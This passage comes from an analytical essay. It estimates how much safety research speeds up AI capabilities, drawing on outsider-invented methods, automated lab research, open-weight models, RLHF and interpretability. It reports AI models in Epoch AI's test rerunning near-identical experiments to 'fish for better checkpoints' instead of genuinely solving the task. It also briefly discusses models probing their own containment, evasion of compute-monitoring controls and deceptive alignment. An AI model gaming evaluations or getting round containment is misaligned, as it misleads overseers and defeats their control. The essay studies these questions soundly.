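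The last column uses the same chances and c as before. The highest r is more than five times the lowest, but the results differ by a factor of less than four because the formula uses the logarithm of r. Changing p(works at scale) from 1% to 20% would make a much bigger difference.

Part of the disagreement is about what r means. Davidson guesses that a company calculates r by estimating how much computation last year's methods would have needed to match this year's model. This year's model is usually larger, so the estimate includes the extra benefit that some methods bring at larger scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme formula, in which better algorithms improve AI only up to a limit set by the available computing power. Under this formula, r has no fixed value, and a better method can bring no benefit until more computing power is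 available.

Progress may also have sped up in 2026. In November OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the data for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen roughly seven times faster since, by about 0.156 a year.

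If every doubling of efficiency lowered loss by the same amount, and better methods caused the whole change, the field would make as much progress in a day as it used to make in a week. Her d would fall to less than three days, and the 28 minutes would fall to four minutes. But r would have to be over 300,000 a year, which is absurd, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

A forum user, gw (2026), gives a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it produced a model that combined two years of research and quickly trained larger ones with unused computing power. If so, the steep part of the curve reflects a backlog being cleared, and r should be averaged over a longer period. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter who thinks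 that gains in computing efficiency are a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

Loss is an incomplete guide to capability because it leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR acknowledged in December that two such indexes show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. METR hypothesised that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs.

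A sixfold r therefore still seems a reasonable middle estimate. If it is too low, the researcher's 10% speeds up AI by less time than she thought, because the rest of the field would make the same progress sooner. The speed-up could still be harmful, since each day may matter more when AGI is close.

### What happens if someone else finds it

The value of c depends on what other people would have done without her. Krueger argued that someone else would probably do the same work within about six months. If that is true of her trick, and AGI is five years away, labs that use the trick train slightly better models for six months than they would have otherwise. After that, they have the same methods they would have had without her, because another group would have published the idea by then. AGI arrives on practically the same date, so c is close to zero.

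A head start that ends long before AGI arrives changes the date only if somebody has used it to gain something that lasts.

Finding a trick that makes training cheaper can speed up other AI research in several ways. A lab can run more experiments before someone else would have found the trick, and other researchers can start building on it earlier. If AI systems are doing some of the research, a slightly better model may help find a new method a few months later. The group that would have rediscovered the trick can also work on something else, which could make AI more capable too.

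The head start also counts in full if AGI arrives before the other group finds the trick. That can't happen if AGI is five years away, but a 10% chance of AGI within six months would add about 0.1 to c. If lasting benefits of the kind just described add another 0.1, c reaches the 0.2 used in the worked example. Both 0.1 figures are invented, and somebody with longer timelines could defend a much lower c.

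The six months may also be far too short, if Conjecture is right that few people work at the cutting edge. Even if one lab rediscovers a method, it may keep the result to itself and leave its competitors without it, whereas a public post gives the method to every lab at once.

By late 2026, that someone else could be an AI system. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI chose a recent method called SDPO, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, and two leading models that had never seen it, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. It gave each model a strong existing method as a starting point and 3,000 hours of computation on specialised chips, without internet access, to invent a method comparable to SDPO.

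Neither did. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, apparently by copying older methods it had access to. Its method also slowed training, and adjusting for this reduces the figure to 15%. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

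The models' failure is some evidence that new methods are still hard to replace. If the models had succeeded, any lab could have expected to rediscover a published method for a few thousand dollars, and c would be very low for almost everybody. But they were tested on only one method and worked alone, while a lab can combine them with experienced staff and far more chips. Another assessment, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, also finds that agents don't have enough creativity and judgement, but suggests that better training might overcome these limits.

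The researcher's trick is also easier to find than SDPO. An agent told to reduce the cost of training can test many orders of text and keep the best one. Patel and Han report a similar remark by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements in training data look like something automated researchers could find simply by testing them. She should therefore assume a lower c for her trick than for an idea that takes insight.

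This also affects the rare large case. The worked example used a c of 0.2 for both cases, but an idea worth six months may be much harder for others to reach. If c were 0.5 for the large case, that case would add more than two hours instead of 53 minutes.

Epoch AI also found that two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, could not match the SDPO paper's results, even though they had probably been trained on the paper. Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the method, and Fable 5.1 dropped it after some experiments gave poor results. Human engineers may do better, but a lab that reads about a method still has to make it work in its own system. This affects p(adopted), because the work takes time and computation that the lab could use for something else.

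### From one researcher to a thousand

If 1,000 safety researchers each bring AGI forward by an expected 81 minutes, the expected total is about 56 days. About 19 of those days come from small improvements and 37 from large ones. Each researcher has a 1-in-1,000 chance of making a large improvement, so on average one of them will. But there is a 37% chance that none will, and then the expected total is only about 19 days. If two do, it is about three months.

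The 19-day estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that all 1,000 researchers have a finding like the 10% saving, and most safety researchers never come across one. If only one in 50 does, the small improvements add up to about nine hours. This correction doesn't apply to the 37-day estimate, because the 1 in 1,000 chance was per researcher, not per finding.

Adding up individual effects can also give too low a figure. Suppose two safety researchers would find the same method in the same month, and nobody else would find it for another two years. If either stops, the other still finds it, so each researcher's marginal contribution is almost zero. If both stop, the method arrives two years later. The same could be true of a whole community whose members each argue that the others would do the work anyway. The community's effect depends on how soon people outside it would have made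 the same discoveries.

The researcher should use the 81-minute estimate when deciding about her own work, because she controls only her own project. If she is sure the trick can't lead to anything bigger, she should use the 28-minute estimate instead. The 56-day estimate is better for someone whose decision influences many people, such as a funder, the head of a training programme, or a well-known researcher about to advise everyone in the field to publish more freely.

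A speed-up of only 81 minutes does not settle whether her project is worth doing, because she is one of 1,000 people working on safety and her share of the field's progress may be equally small. She has to compare her own harm with her own benefit, or the field's harm with the field's benefit, and if she is a typical member the two comparisons come out about the same. Her 81 minutes will always look negligible beside everything the field achieves, and no project will ever look worthwhile if its results alone have to outweigh the field's 56 days.

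The best way for her to check whether her trick might be one of the rare large cases is to measure the saving at two or three model sizes. If the saving falls from 10% on her smallest model to 4% on her largest, the trick is behaving like the new optimizers, and even the estimate of 28 minutes is probably too high. If the saving grows from 10% to 20%, the estimate based on a 10% gain no longer applies, and she has a good reason to keep the trick to herself while she works out a new estimate.

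## Judging whether only the leading labs can advance the frontier

In the worked example, a leading lab has a one-in-ten chance of adopting the researcher's trick if it works at scale. Some people would put that chance close to zero, because they believe nobody outside the leading labs can advance the frontier. If they are right, she can publish any of her work without estimating how much it would speed up AI.

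There is a serious case that only the leading labs can advance the frontier. They keep their best methods secret, so an outsider is trying to improve methods she has never seen. Her results come from small models and often fail on large ones, and she can't afford the experiment that would show whether hers do. The labs also pay hundreds of skilled people to look for the kind of saving that someone might find with one rented chip, so they have probably already found whatever she finds, or tried it and dropped it.

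All of this is partly true, but outsiders with small budgets invented several methods that are now used in very large models. The history of four of these methods helps show which steps in the argument are weak.

### Four methods that outsiders invented

A Transformer has no built-in way to represent word order, so its designers have to supply each token's position. *Rotary position embeddings* do this by rotating the numbers that represent a token through an angle that grows with its position, so that when the model compares two tokens, the result depends on how far apart they are. Jianlin Su, who worked at the Chinese company Zhuiyi Technology, described the idea on his blog in early 2021. He and his colleagues published a paper that April, and ran its experiments on two cloud servers. In translation, the method raised a standard quality score only from 27.3 to 27.5.

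EleutherAI, a volunteer group that trained open models with donated computing power, then tried rotary embeddings on models with more than a billion parameters and found that the models learned about 30% faster than with the usual way of marking positions. EleutherAI used rotary embeddings in its own 6-billion-parameter model in June 2021, and Google used them in its 540-billion-parameter PaLM in April 2022, a year after Su's paper.

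Tri Dao and four colleagues at Stanford and the University at Buffalo published *FlashAttention* in May 2022. A Transformer compares each token with many others, and standard code wrote the resulting table to the chip's main memory and read it back, which often took longer than the arithmetic. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks that fit in a much smaller and faster memory, so it never has to store the whole table. Using this method on eight A100 chips, the team trained a small version of GPT-2 in 2.7 days, compared with 4.7 days for Nvidia's own optimised code. Nine months later, Meta released LLaMA, which had up to 65 billion parameters and was trained using part of the method. Meta did not report the gain from that part separately.

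*Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, is a simpler alternative to RLHF. RLHF trains a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then uses reinforcement learning to train the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Six Stanford researchers showed in May 2023 that they could skip the second model and train directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less so. They tested this on models with up to 6 billion parameters. In a summarising task, GPT-4 rated the DPO model's summaries above human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a model trained with standard reinforcement learning. The French company Mistral used DPO for Mixtral in December 2023, and Meta used it for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Meta reported that DPO took less computation than reinforcement learning and worked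 better, but didn't say by how much.

Muon, the optimizer from the nanoGPT speedrun, had the most modest origin. Keller Jordan, who was not working at a leading lab, developed it with several collaborators in late 2024. While AdamW adjusts the size of each parameter's update separately, Muon treats a whole grid of parameters together and evens out the update so that a few directions don't dominate it. Muon cut the contest record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9 on eight H100s. At $2.50 per chip-hour, a run of that length cost about $8.

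The Chinese lab Moonshot modified Muon and reported in February 2025 that its version reached the same loss as AdamW with about half the computation. In July, nine months after Muon's first record, Moonshot released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with a version of Muon. OpenAI had hired Jordan by then. The size of Muon's gain is still in doubt, because the new optimizers that Wen and colleagues tested lost most of their advantage on larger models. Training Kimi K2 again with AdamW would settle the question, but nobody has published that comparison.

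In three of these cases, others with more computing power tested the method at scale, so the inventors did not have to. EleutherAI tested rotary embeddings, Moonshot tested Muon, and a series of open-model developers tested DPO. An outsider who publishes can therefore advance the frontier without being able to afford a frontier experiment. FlashAttention hardly needed such a test, because it gives the same output as the code it replaces, apart from rounding. Its inventors only had to measure its speed, which they could do on one server.

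### Allowing for the failures

These four methods are famous because they worked, so judging outsiders by them will overrate what outsiders can do. By 2021 Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig at the University of Tübingen had listed more than a hundred optimizers for deep learning. Developers have reported using only a handful of them in very large language models. Dozens of variants of DPO have appeared since 2023, and most have had little visible use. A success rate of a few per cent is about what the earlier tests of Transformer changes would suggest.

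Another way to reduce the bias is to start from a lab's model and trace where its parts came from. OpenAI made this possible in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download, and described their design. Of the nine design choices with a fairly clear origin, Google or OpenAI introduced four, including mixture of experts, in which only a few parts of the network process each token.

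The other five came wholly or partly from elsewhere. Four of them are rotary embeddings, a way of extending rotary embeddings to longer texts, FlashAttention, and a method from the University of Edinburgh for keeping the numbers inside the network at a steady size. The fifth is a small change to attention, which OpenAI compared to earlier work that included a blog post in which the programmer Evan Miller proposed something similar without testing it.

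So outsiders supplied about half of the parts but probably much less than half of the benefit, because mixture of experts alone may matter more than the other eight parts combined. The count also omits whatever OpenAI chose not to describe, including most of its work on training data and reinforcement learning.

Secrecy is only a partial obstacle to outsiders advancing the frontier. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design, training text and computing power, and the leading labs have mostly followed that practice since. This makes an outsider more likely to duplicate something a lab already has, which lowers her marginal contribution. But the labs can still read what she publishes. Secrecy mainly hides whether they have used it, so a list of known adoptions probably misses some.

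### The university estimate

An older estimate makes outsiders look much more important. In the late 2010s, Mackenzie and Hidysmith estimated that perhaps 80% of the insights behind AI's capabilities came from university researchers. They based this figure on a list of major technical insights in the history of AI and who discovered each. The list was meant for forecasting. If progress depends on accumulating insights, forecasters can guess what fraction of the necessary ones already exist, then use the past rate of discovery to estimate when the rest will be found.

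The estimate has been popular with people who want safety researchers to work in universities. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* argues that academics in neighbouring fields contribute at least as much to AI safety, to within an order of magnitude, as the effective altruism movement does. But if universities are that productive, they are also productive at capability research, and an extra academic may well advance capability more than alignment.

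The 80% figure is a flawed guide to the present because it covers decades when almost everyone who studied AI worked at a university, and because it counts every insight equally. Weighting insights by their effect nearly reverses the result, since the two innovations that dominate the breakdown by Gundlach and colleagues both came from companies. Google developed the Transformer, and DeepMind developed the rule for balancing a model's size against its amount of training text.

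Even this depends on how one divides the credit, because a university idea can be essential to a method that a company later makes valuable. The Transformer is built around attention, which Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio introduced for translation at the University of Montreal in 2014.

Since the estimate, companies have taken over most of the expensive work. Stanford's AI Index credited industry with nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024. That count is weak evidence of who had the ideas in the models, but it shows how few academics can now test an idea at full size. The 80% is best read as evidence that researchers without much computing power can have very important ideas, not as a usable estimate of how often they do so today.

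### How much computing power an outsider needs

In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in AI capability in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, 10^26 operations would cost about $170 million on H100s running at 40% of their top speed. That is still several thousand times the cost of one of the safety experiments by Tice and colleagues, but less than most outside estimates.

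Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent, because a lab discovers better methods by running many experiments, which need computing power. The first statement therefore favours outsiders less than it might seem to, even though ideas cost less than data centres.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that makes the trade-off explicit:

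progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

Suppose an outside group has 1% of a lab's labour and 0.01% of its computing power. Having less labour slows its progress by a factor of 100^0.55, or about 13, and having less computing power slows it by a further factor of 10,000^0.45, or about 63. The group therefore progresses at about 1/800 of the lab's pace. Since it has 1/100 of the labour, each person in it achieves about an eighth as much as a person in the lab.

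The formula is a rough description of a whole lab, and nobody has shown that it holds for a professor with three students. It also assumes that a group has to test its own ideas, and Su and Jordan tested theirs only in part. But an eighth seems a more believable penalty than the near-total one implied by the claim that only the leading labs can advance the frontier.

Small experiments also make outsiders less likely to pursue methods that, like the Transformer, become more valuable with scale. In Davidson's invented example, mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. On the same assumptions, the smaller run would cost less than $200 and the larger one about $17 million. A student who saw only the smaller gain might reasonably give up on the method. Outsiders are better placed to find methods that already show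 most of their value on a small model, which are also the cheapest for a lab to find.

### How hard the labs already search

The labs searched for such methods much more intensively during 2026. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. A November sequel, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the completion rate rose from 13% to 35%.

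The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. On average, each researcher's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days every day. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that some of the improvement may have come from staff learning which tasks to delegate. Long running times are also weak evidence of good work, and the researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about "AI slop" and poor research judgement.

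This search is more likely to find the 10% trick than an original idea. OpenAI's interviewees credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead.

Automation may also make labs more likely to adopt outsiders' ideas. OpenAI reported that people still choose which ideas to pursue, and a published method has to compete for their attention. If an agent can build and test a method overnight, a lab can try many more of them, so p(adopted) may rise even as c falls. Epoch AI's test with SDPO suggests that agents can't yet build and test published methods reliably.

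It is also unclear how much of the labs' recent speed comes from the agents. According to The Rundown AI, METR found that Anthropic was improving on clearly defined benchmarks at 1.9 times its historical rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of this, and put the share at 80%. Tadepalli argues that the share is below half, because a lab whose researchers work faster will also buy more computing power for their experiments. If he is right, agents will help outsiders less than one might hope, because a student can rent the same public models as everyone else but still can't afford the computing power for such experiments.

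The leading labs put enormous effort into programming and mathematics and almost none into many other skills. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that has built speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. An outsider can greatly improve AI at a neglected skill like this without bringing AGI any closer.

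Some neglected skills are more worrying. A safety researcher might, for instance, make models much better at finding weaknesses in the systems meant to contain them. Companies probably aren't working hard on that skill for its own sake, so her effect on it could be large even though she has little effect on how well models program or do mathematics.

### The second frontier

An outsider may find it easier to advance *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download. These models are not far behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each major open model with the first publicly available closed model to reach its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights a month before. The best American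 open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measurements give similar results. Mozilla used the length of the tasks that models can complete to estimate a lag of about 4.4 months, and Epoch AI put it at four months. All these figures compare public models, and as Raschka points out, the labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

Open-weight developers have reasons to be more receptive to outsiders' ideas than the leading labs. They generally have fewer chips, so a saving is worth more to them. Many publish technical reports that let an outsider see what their models lack, and she can also run her experiments on the models. An open-weight developer was the first known to use Muon in a very large model. But when Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases, it found that none included the full recipe for its training data. The researcher with the 10% saving therefore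 can't tell whether Kimi's developers already order their text better.

Speeding up open models does not necessarily bring AGI sooner. If the leading labs reach AGI first, an improvement that only open developers use changes how soon everyone else follows. By the earlier estimate, a 10% saving amounts to about 19 days. If every open developer used it and no leading lab did, it could reduce Raschka's gap from 93 days to about 74. That would leave less time between the first dangerous model and one that anyone can download, which could not then be recalled. But the leading labs would read about the method too, and competition from better open models might make them move faster.

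The amount of computation needed for training also affects who can advance the frontier. backslashN (2026) worries in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's figure of 10^26 operations undermines plans to control AI by monitoring large clusters of chips. One such plan would let everyone publish better training methods, on the assumption that only monitored clusters were big enough to use them. A reply points out that Anthropic's statement covers most of its 2026 models and that the largest probably needed more. Even so, each published method that reduces the computation needed for training also reduces the hardware a hidden project would need.

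A limit on the leading labs would increase this difference. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that labs agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Under such a limit, a cheaper training method would let a lab reach the agreed loss at lower cost but not go further. Developers outside the agreement could use the whole saving to go further. At the start of December 2026 this was still a proposal, and Kaplan saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

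### Which work is most likely to reach frontier models

People outside the leading labs can advance the frontier, but most small projects are unlikely to. The table ranks kinds of work by the chance that a result its finder considers promising will end up in a frontier model. The odds are rough guesses, and the order is more reliable.

| Kind of work | Typical place and resources | Rough chance |
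|---|---|---|
| Training methods tested on the lab's own large models | Leading lab | 1 in 4 |
| Published methods that have already helped a very large open model | Well-funded open-weight developer | 1 in 5 |
| Faster code that gives the same output | University or small company with a few current chips | 1 in 10 |
| Simpler ways to train a finished model further, tested on several billion parameters | University group | 1 in 30 |
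| New optimizers and network designs, tested on about a billion parameters or fewer | University group or independent researcher | 1 in 100 |
| Accidental savings on a small model | Safety researcher with one or a few chips | 1 in 200 |
| Reproductions of known results, and theory without a method | Anyone | Below 1 in 1,000 |

The 1 in 200 figure comes from the earlier estimate for the 10% trick. New optimizers and designs rank slightly higher because the people who propose them usually argue for their adoption and release code that others can run. Faster code ranks far above both because it avoids most of the uncertainty about scale.

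A result can also move up the table after its inventor has stopped working on it. Rotary embeddings were first described in a blog post that reported a gain of 0.2 points, and their prospects improved when EleutherAI tested them on larger models. If the researcher posts her trick and an open-weight developer reports that it saved 10% on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, the chance that a leading lab uses it rises from 1 in 200 to closer to 1 in 5, and by then she can't withdraw it.

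## Checking the record: safety work that made AI more capable

Most of the researcher's 81 minutes comes from a guess that one safety researcher in 1,000 would find something that brings AGI forward by months. Past cases are the best evidence on that guess. People who argue about it often cite three: a training method that helped to produce ChatGPT, research into what happens inside neural networks, and tests of whether models can act on their own.

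For each case, it helps to know what the researchers did and why, who used the result, what it changed, and how much later it would have come without them.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Some tasks, such as a backflip, are hard to define with a formula but easy to judge by comparing two attempts. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used such comparisons to train a simulated robot. The robot moved at random at first, and a person compared pairs of clips of it, each a second or two long. A separate network, the *reward model*, learned to predict which clip the person would choose. Reinforcement learning then trained the robot to move in ways that the reward model scored highly, while the person continued to compare new clips. The robot learned to backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took the person less than an hour.

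In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) explains why he did this. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people rate a system's actions and train it towards the ones they rated highly. He expected this to run into trouble eventually, because people can't judge actions they don't understand, and because a system might behave well until it was too late to stop it. He wanted to work on remedies, but most of the machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had no reason to care about its deeper faults.

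The method took several years to reach language models. Christiano tried a prototype in 2017 that didn't look promising. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, started a larger team that got the method working on language models in 2019. Another group at OpenAI then used it to build InstructGPT, which the company announced in January 2022. The group first had people write good answers to users' requests and trained GPT-3 to imitate them, a step known as *supervised fine-tuning*. Then they had people rank several of the model's answers to the same request, trained a reward model on the rankings, and used it to train the language model further by reinforcement learning, as with the robot.

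Human raters preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In their judgment, the training improved the output more than making the model over 100 times larger. Part of the advantage arose because GPT-3 performed worse without a careful prompt. Raters preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included some examples of good answers.

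ChatGPT, which was trained in a similar way, came out in November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months later. Microsoft and Google were soon racing to put chatbots into their search engines.

### Christiano's defence

Christiano published his defence of the work that January. He argues that researchers can't study the failures of RLHF, or persuade anyone else to worry about them, until somebody has built it. More ambitious proposals need the same parts. In *debate*, for example, two AI systems argue before a human judge, and training depends on the judge's verdicts. He adds that safety researchers who avoid all useful engineering will be bad at putting their ideas into practice when it matters.

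He then responds to the argument that RLHF speeds up AI by making it more profitable. He says RLHF was not very important to companies' income at the time, because imitating good answers worked nearly as well and other tricks could fix the most obvious faults. He adds that RLHF would matter more as models improved, but somebody else would certainly have developed it by then.

He also thinks it would be unwise to slow AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want. He compares this to lobbying against improvements to the tax code in the hope that more painful taxes will make the public oppose new ones.

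Christiano also argues that going without RLHF would create an *overhang*, a gap between what AI could already do and what people have noticed or paid for. People would underestimate language models for longer, so investment would stay low for a while and then jump. Progress would be slower at first but more abrupt later, which he thinks cancels most of the benefit of going slower. He would rather the training run for the first transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, since that leaves less room for a sudden increase afterwards.

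Some critics say that RLHF hides problems by teaching models to look well behaved. Christiano answers that researchers can still train models without it, and that RLHF helps them produce realistic examples of a model misleading its judges. He thinks the claim that RLHF is more dangerous than imitation is probably false for equally useful models, though he is unsure. He takes more seriously the objection that the whole approach can't work, because if that were true, most of the benefits he lists would not be real. But he thinks the existing arguments make deceptive AI plausible, not anything like 90% likely.

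The overhang argument has held up worst. It works only if something other than investment limits later progress, and that limit was usually assumed to be the supply of chips. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, points out in *What just happened?* (2026) that AI investment made up 39% of real growth in the US economy in the first nine months of 2025, and much of that investment went into chips. A commenter under his post defends a narrower version, in which an early start means that the world has fewer chips when AI reaches any given level, and so more months to study nearly dangerous systems. That would follow if the early start didn't also make chips available sooner, but ChatGPT almost certainly did.

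### Ten billion dollars

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied under Christiano's post that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capability, and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. He also remembered earlier arguments in which people working on RLHF had denied that it would remove an obstacle to selling AI.

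Christiano thought ChatGPT had instead succeeded because it was free and easy to use, and because most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought they would have found out soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He considered reinforcement learning a modest improvement, judging by two GPT-3.5 models that OpenAI had offered to developers. The earlier one had learned by imitating highly rated answers, and the later one by reinforcement learning.

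Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the amount of money than they first seemed to. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano was willing to accept. They still disagreed about the money's effect on timelines. Habryka thought it would go towards AGI much more directly than most AI investment, and he allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made competition far more intense.

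Their estimates cover the effect of the whole ChatGPT release, so they have to be multiplied by the share of that effect that depended on RLHF. The 10% in the table is an assumption. It is low because Christiano expected that a version of ChatGPT without reinforcement learning would have had a very similar effect.

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Time by which ChatGPT's release brought AGI forward | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
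| Share that depended on RLHF | 10% (assumed) | At least 50% |
| Time by which RLHF brought AGI forward | About 1 to 3 days | At least 4 to 8 weeks |

In a footnote added much later, Christiano made a "wild" guess about all his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including early language model training. He thought it had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI a few days closer. That would put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten.

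To reach a figure this low, Christiano has to assume either that imitation alone would have produced a nearly equal chatbot or that somebody else would have added RLHF almost as soon. Google's LaMDA is some evidence for the first assumption, since it could hold a decent conversation by early 2022 without reinforcement learning. For the second, Christiano points to John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3, so he would probably have tried something similar.

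Habryka has to assume that neither would have happened soon. His best evidence is Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to its search engine in February 2023, which became notorious for threatening and insulting users. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka concluded that a company couldn't sell a chatbot trained that way. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Sydney is a weak test of RLHF because it is only one product and its training history is unknown.

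Ngo agrees with Habryka and cites InstructGPT, which beat a model 100 times its size. He believes the larger model had supervised fine-tuning, which would make this a direct comparison of reinforcement learning with imitation. But the InstructGPT paper's main result compares it with plain GPT-3, so it doesn't show which step of the training helped. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, also pointed out to him that InstructGPT had been trained on the preferences of the same people who then judged it. Ngo conceded that allowing for this might shrink the advantage a lot.

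His view has better support from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis had doubted that RLHF would work, but changed his mind after his staff tried it on a chatbot called Sparrow. "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot," he said. But Hassabis was comparing RLHF with raw networks, not with networks carefully trained by imitation. On this evidence, Christiano's figure looks somewhat low and Habryka's rather high, and a week or two seems a fair guess for how far RLHF brought forward the date of AGI.

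RLHF might have come a year or two later without Christiano's group, but it is hard to say who else would have developed it. Habryka noted that Anthropic was the only other lab he knew of with its own RLHF system, and that former OpenAI staff had built it. He overlooked DeepMind's Sparrow, announced two months before ChatGPT, but Irving had led that project after leaving OpenAI. Even Schulman had co-written a well-known paper on AI safety. Any one of these people was fairly replaceable, but the safety community as a whole was much less so.

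The same delay also limits the benefit. Christiano wanted to build RLHF early so that he could start on what came next. If others would have built it a year later, he gained a year at most. In the comments he admits that most of the follow-up work didn't succeed with GPT-3. He had expected methods like debate to start working on models about 100 times smaller than they turned out to need, so he could have waited and worked on something else. This seems to deserve more weight than anything in his original list, because much of the safety benefit had to wait for larger models, while companies could use RLHF straight away.

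### Interpretability and the hippos

*Interpretability* researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network. In 2022 a team at Anthropic described *induction heads*, parts of a Transformer that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Okafor" and the word "Mrs" appears again, an induction head finds the earlier "Mrs" and makes the word that followed it, "Okafor", more likely to come next. The team, which wanted to understand models rather than improve them, argued that induction heads account for much of a model's ability to learn from its prompt.

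That December, a group that included Tri Dao, who co-invented FlashAttention, published a new network design called H3, short for "Hungry Hungry Hippos". Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation a Transformer needs to compare the text's tokens. *State space models* keep a running summary instead, and their computation grows only a little faster than the length of the text. But they were worse than Transformers at language, and the H3 team wanted to know why.

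*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* traces how Anthropic's interpretability work helped a team design H3. The team sketched how a two-layer Transformer could look up an item it had seen earlier, and credited Anthropic's induction heads paper for the idea. They then gave small models two artificial tests, one of which required them to behave like an induction head. A Transformer scored 100% on that test, and an existing state space model scored 36%. The team designed H3 to remember tokens and compare them with later ones, and it also scored 100%.

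On real text, a 125-million-parameter H3 model came close to a Transformer, and a hybrid that kept two attention layers did slightly better than the Transformer. Larger hybrids generated text 2.4 times as fast as Transformers. The paper introducing Hyena, a related design from February 2023, also credited interpretability research. Hyena matched a Transformer's quality with 20% less training computation, and its replacement for attention was 100 times as fast as attention on texts of 64,000 tokens. These models were small, and the 20% saving is only twice what the researcher saved by reordering her training text.

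No leading lab is known to have used H3 or Hyena in a frontier language model, though most labs keep their designs secret. But Dao and Albert Gu built on H3 in a design called Mamba, which they also tested on an induction heads task. Nvidia and Alibaba have since released large open-weight models that mix attention with Mamba or similar layers. Hyena's best-known use is in biology, where the 40-billion-parameter model Evo 2 uses a version of it to process DNA.

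Interpretability gave the H3 team a good memory test and an explanation of what their design lacked. But other researchers had used similar tests for years, and work on state space models had started independently of interpretability. Without Anthropic's paper, the team would probably have found the weakness at most a few months later.

In a 2023 argument about whether safety researchers could avoid speeding up AI, one participant asked for one major advance that transparency research had decisively influenced. Someone offered Hyena. That was a reasonable answer at the time, but Hyena never became a major advance in language models. Mamba would be a better candidate today, though calling the influence decisive would still be an overstatement. A commenter under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* knew of other papers that credited interpretability for a capability gain, but said none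 of those gains had reached the best models.

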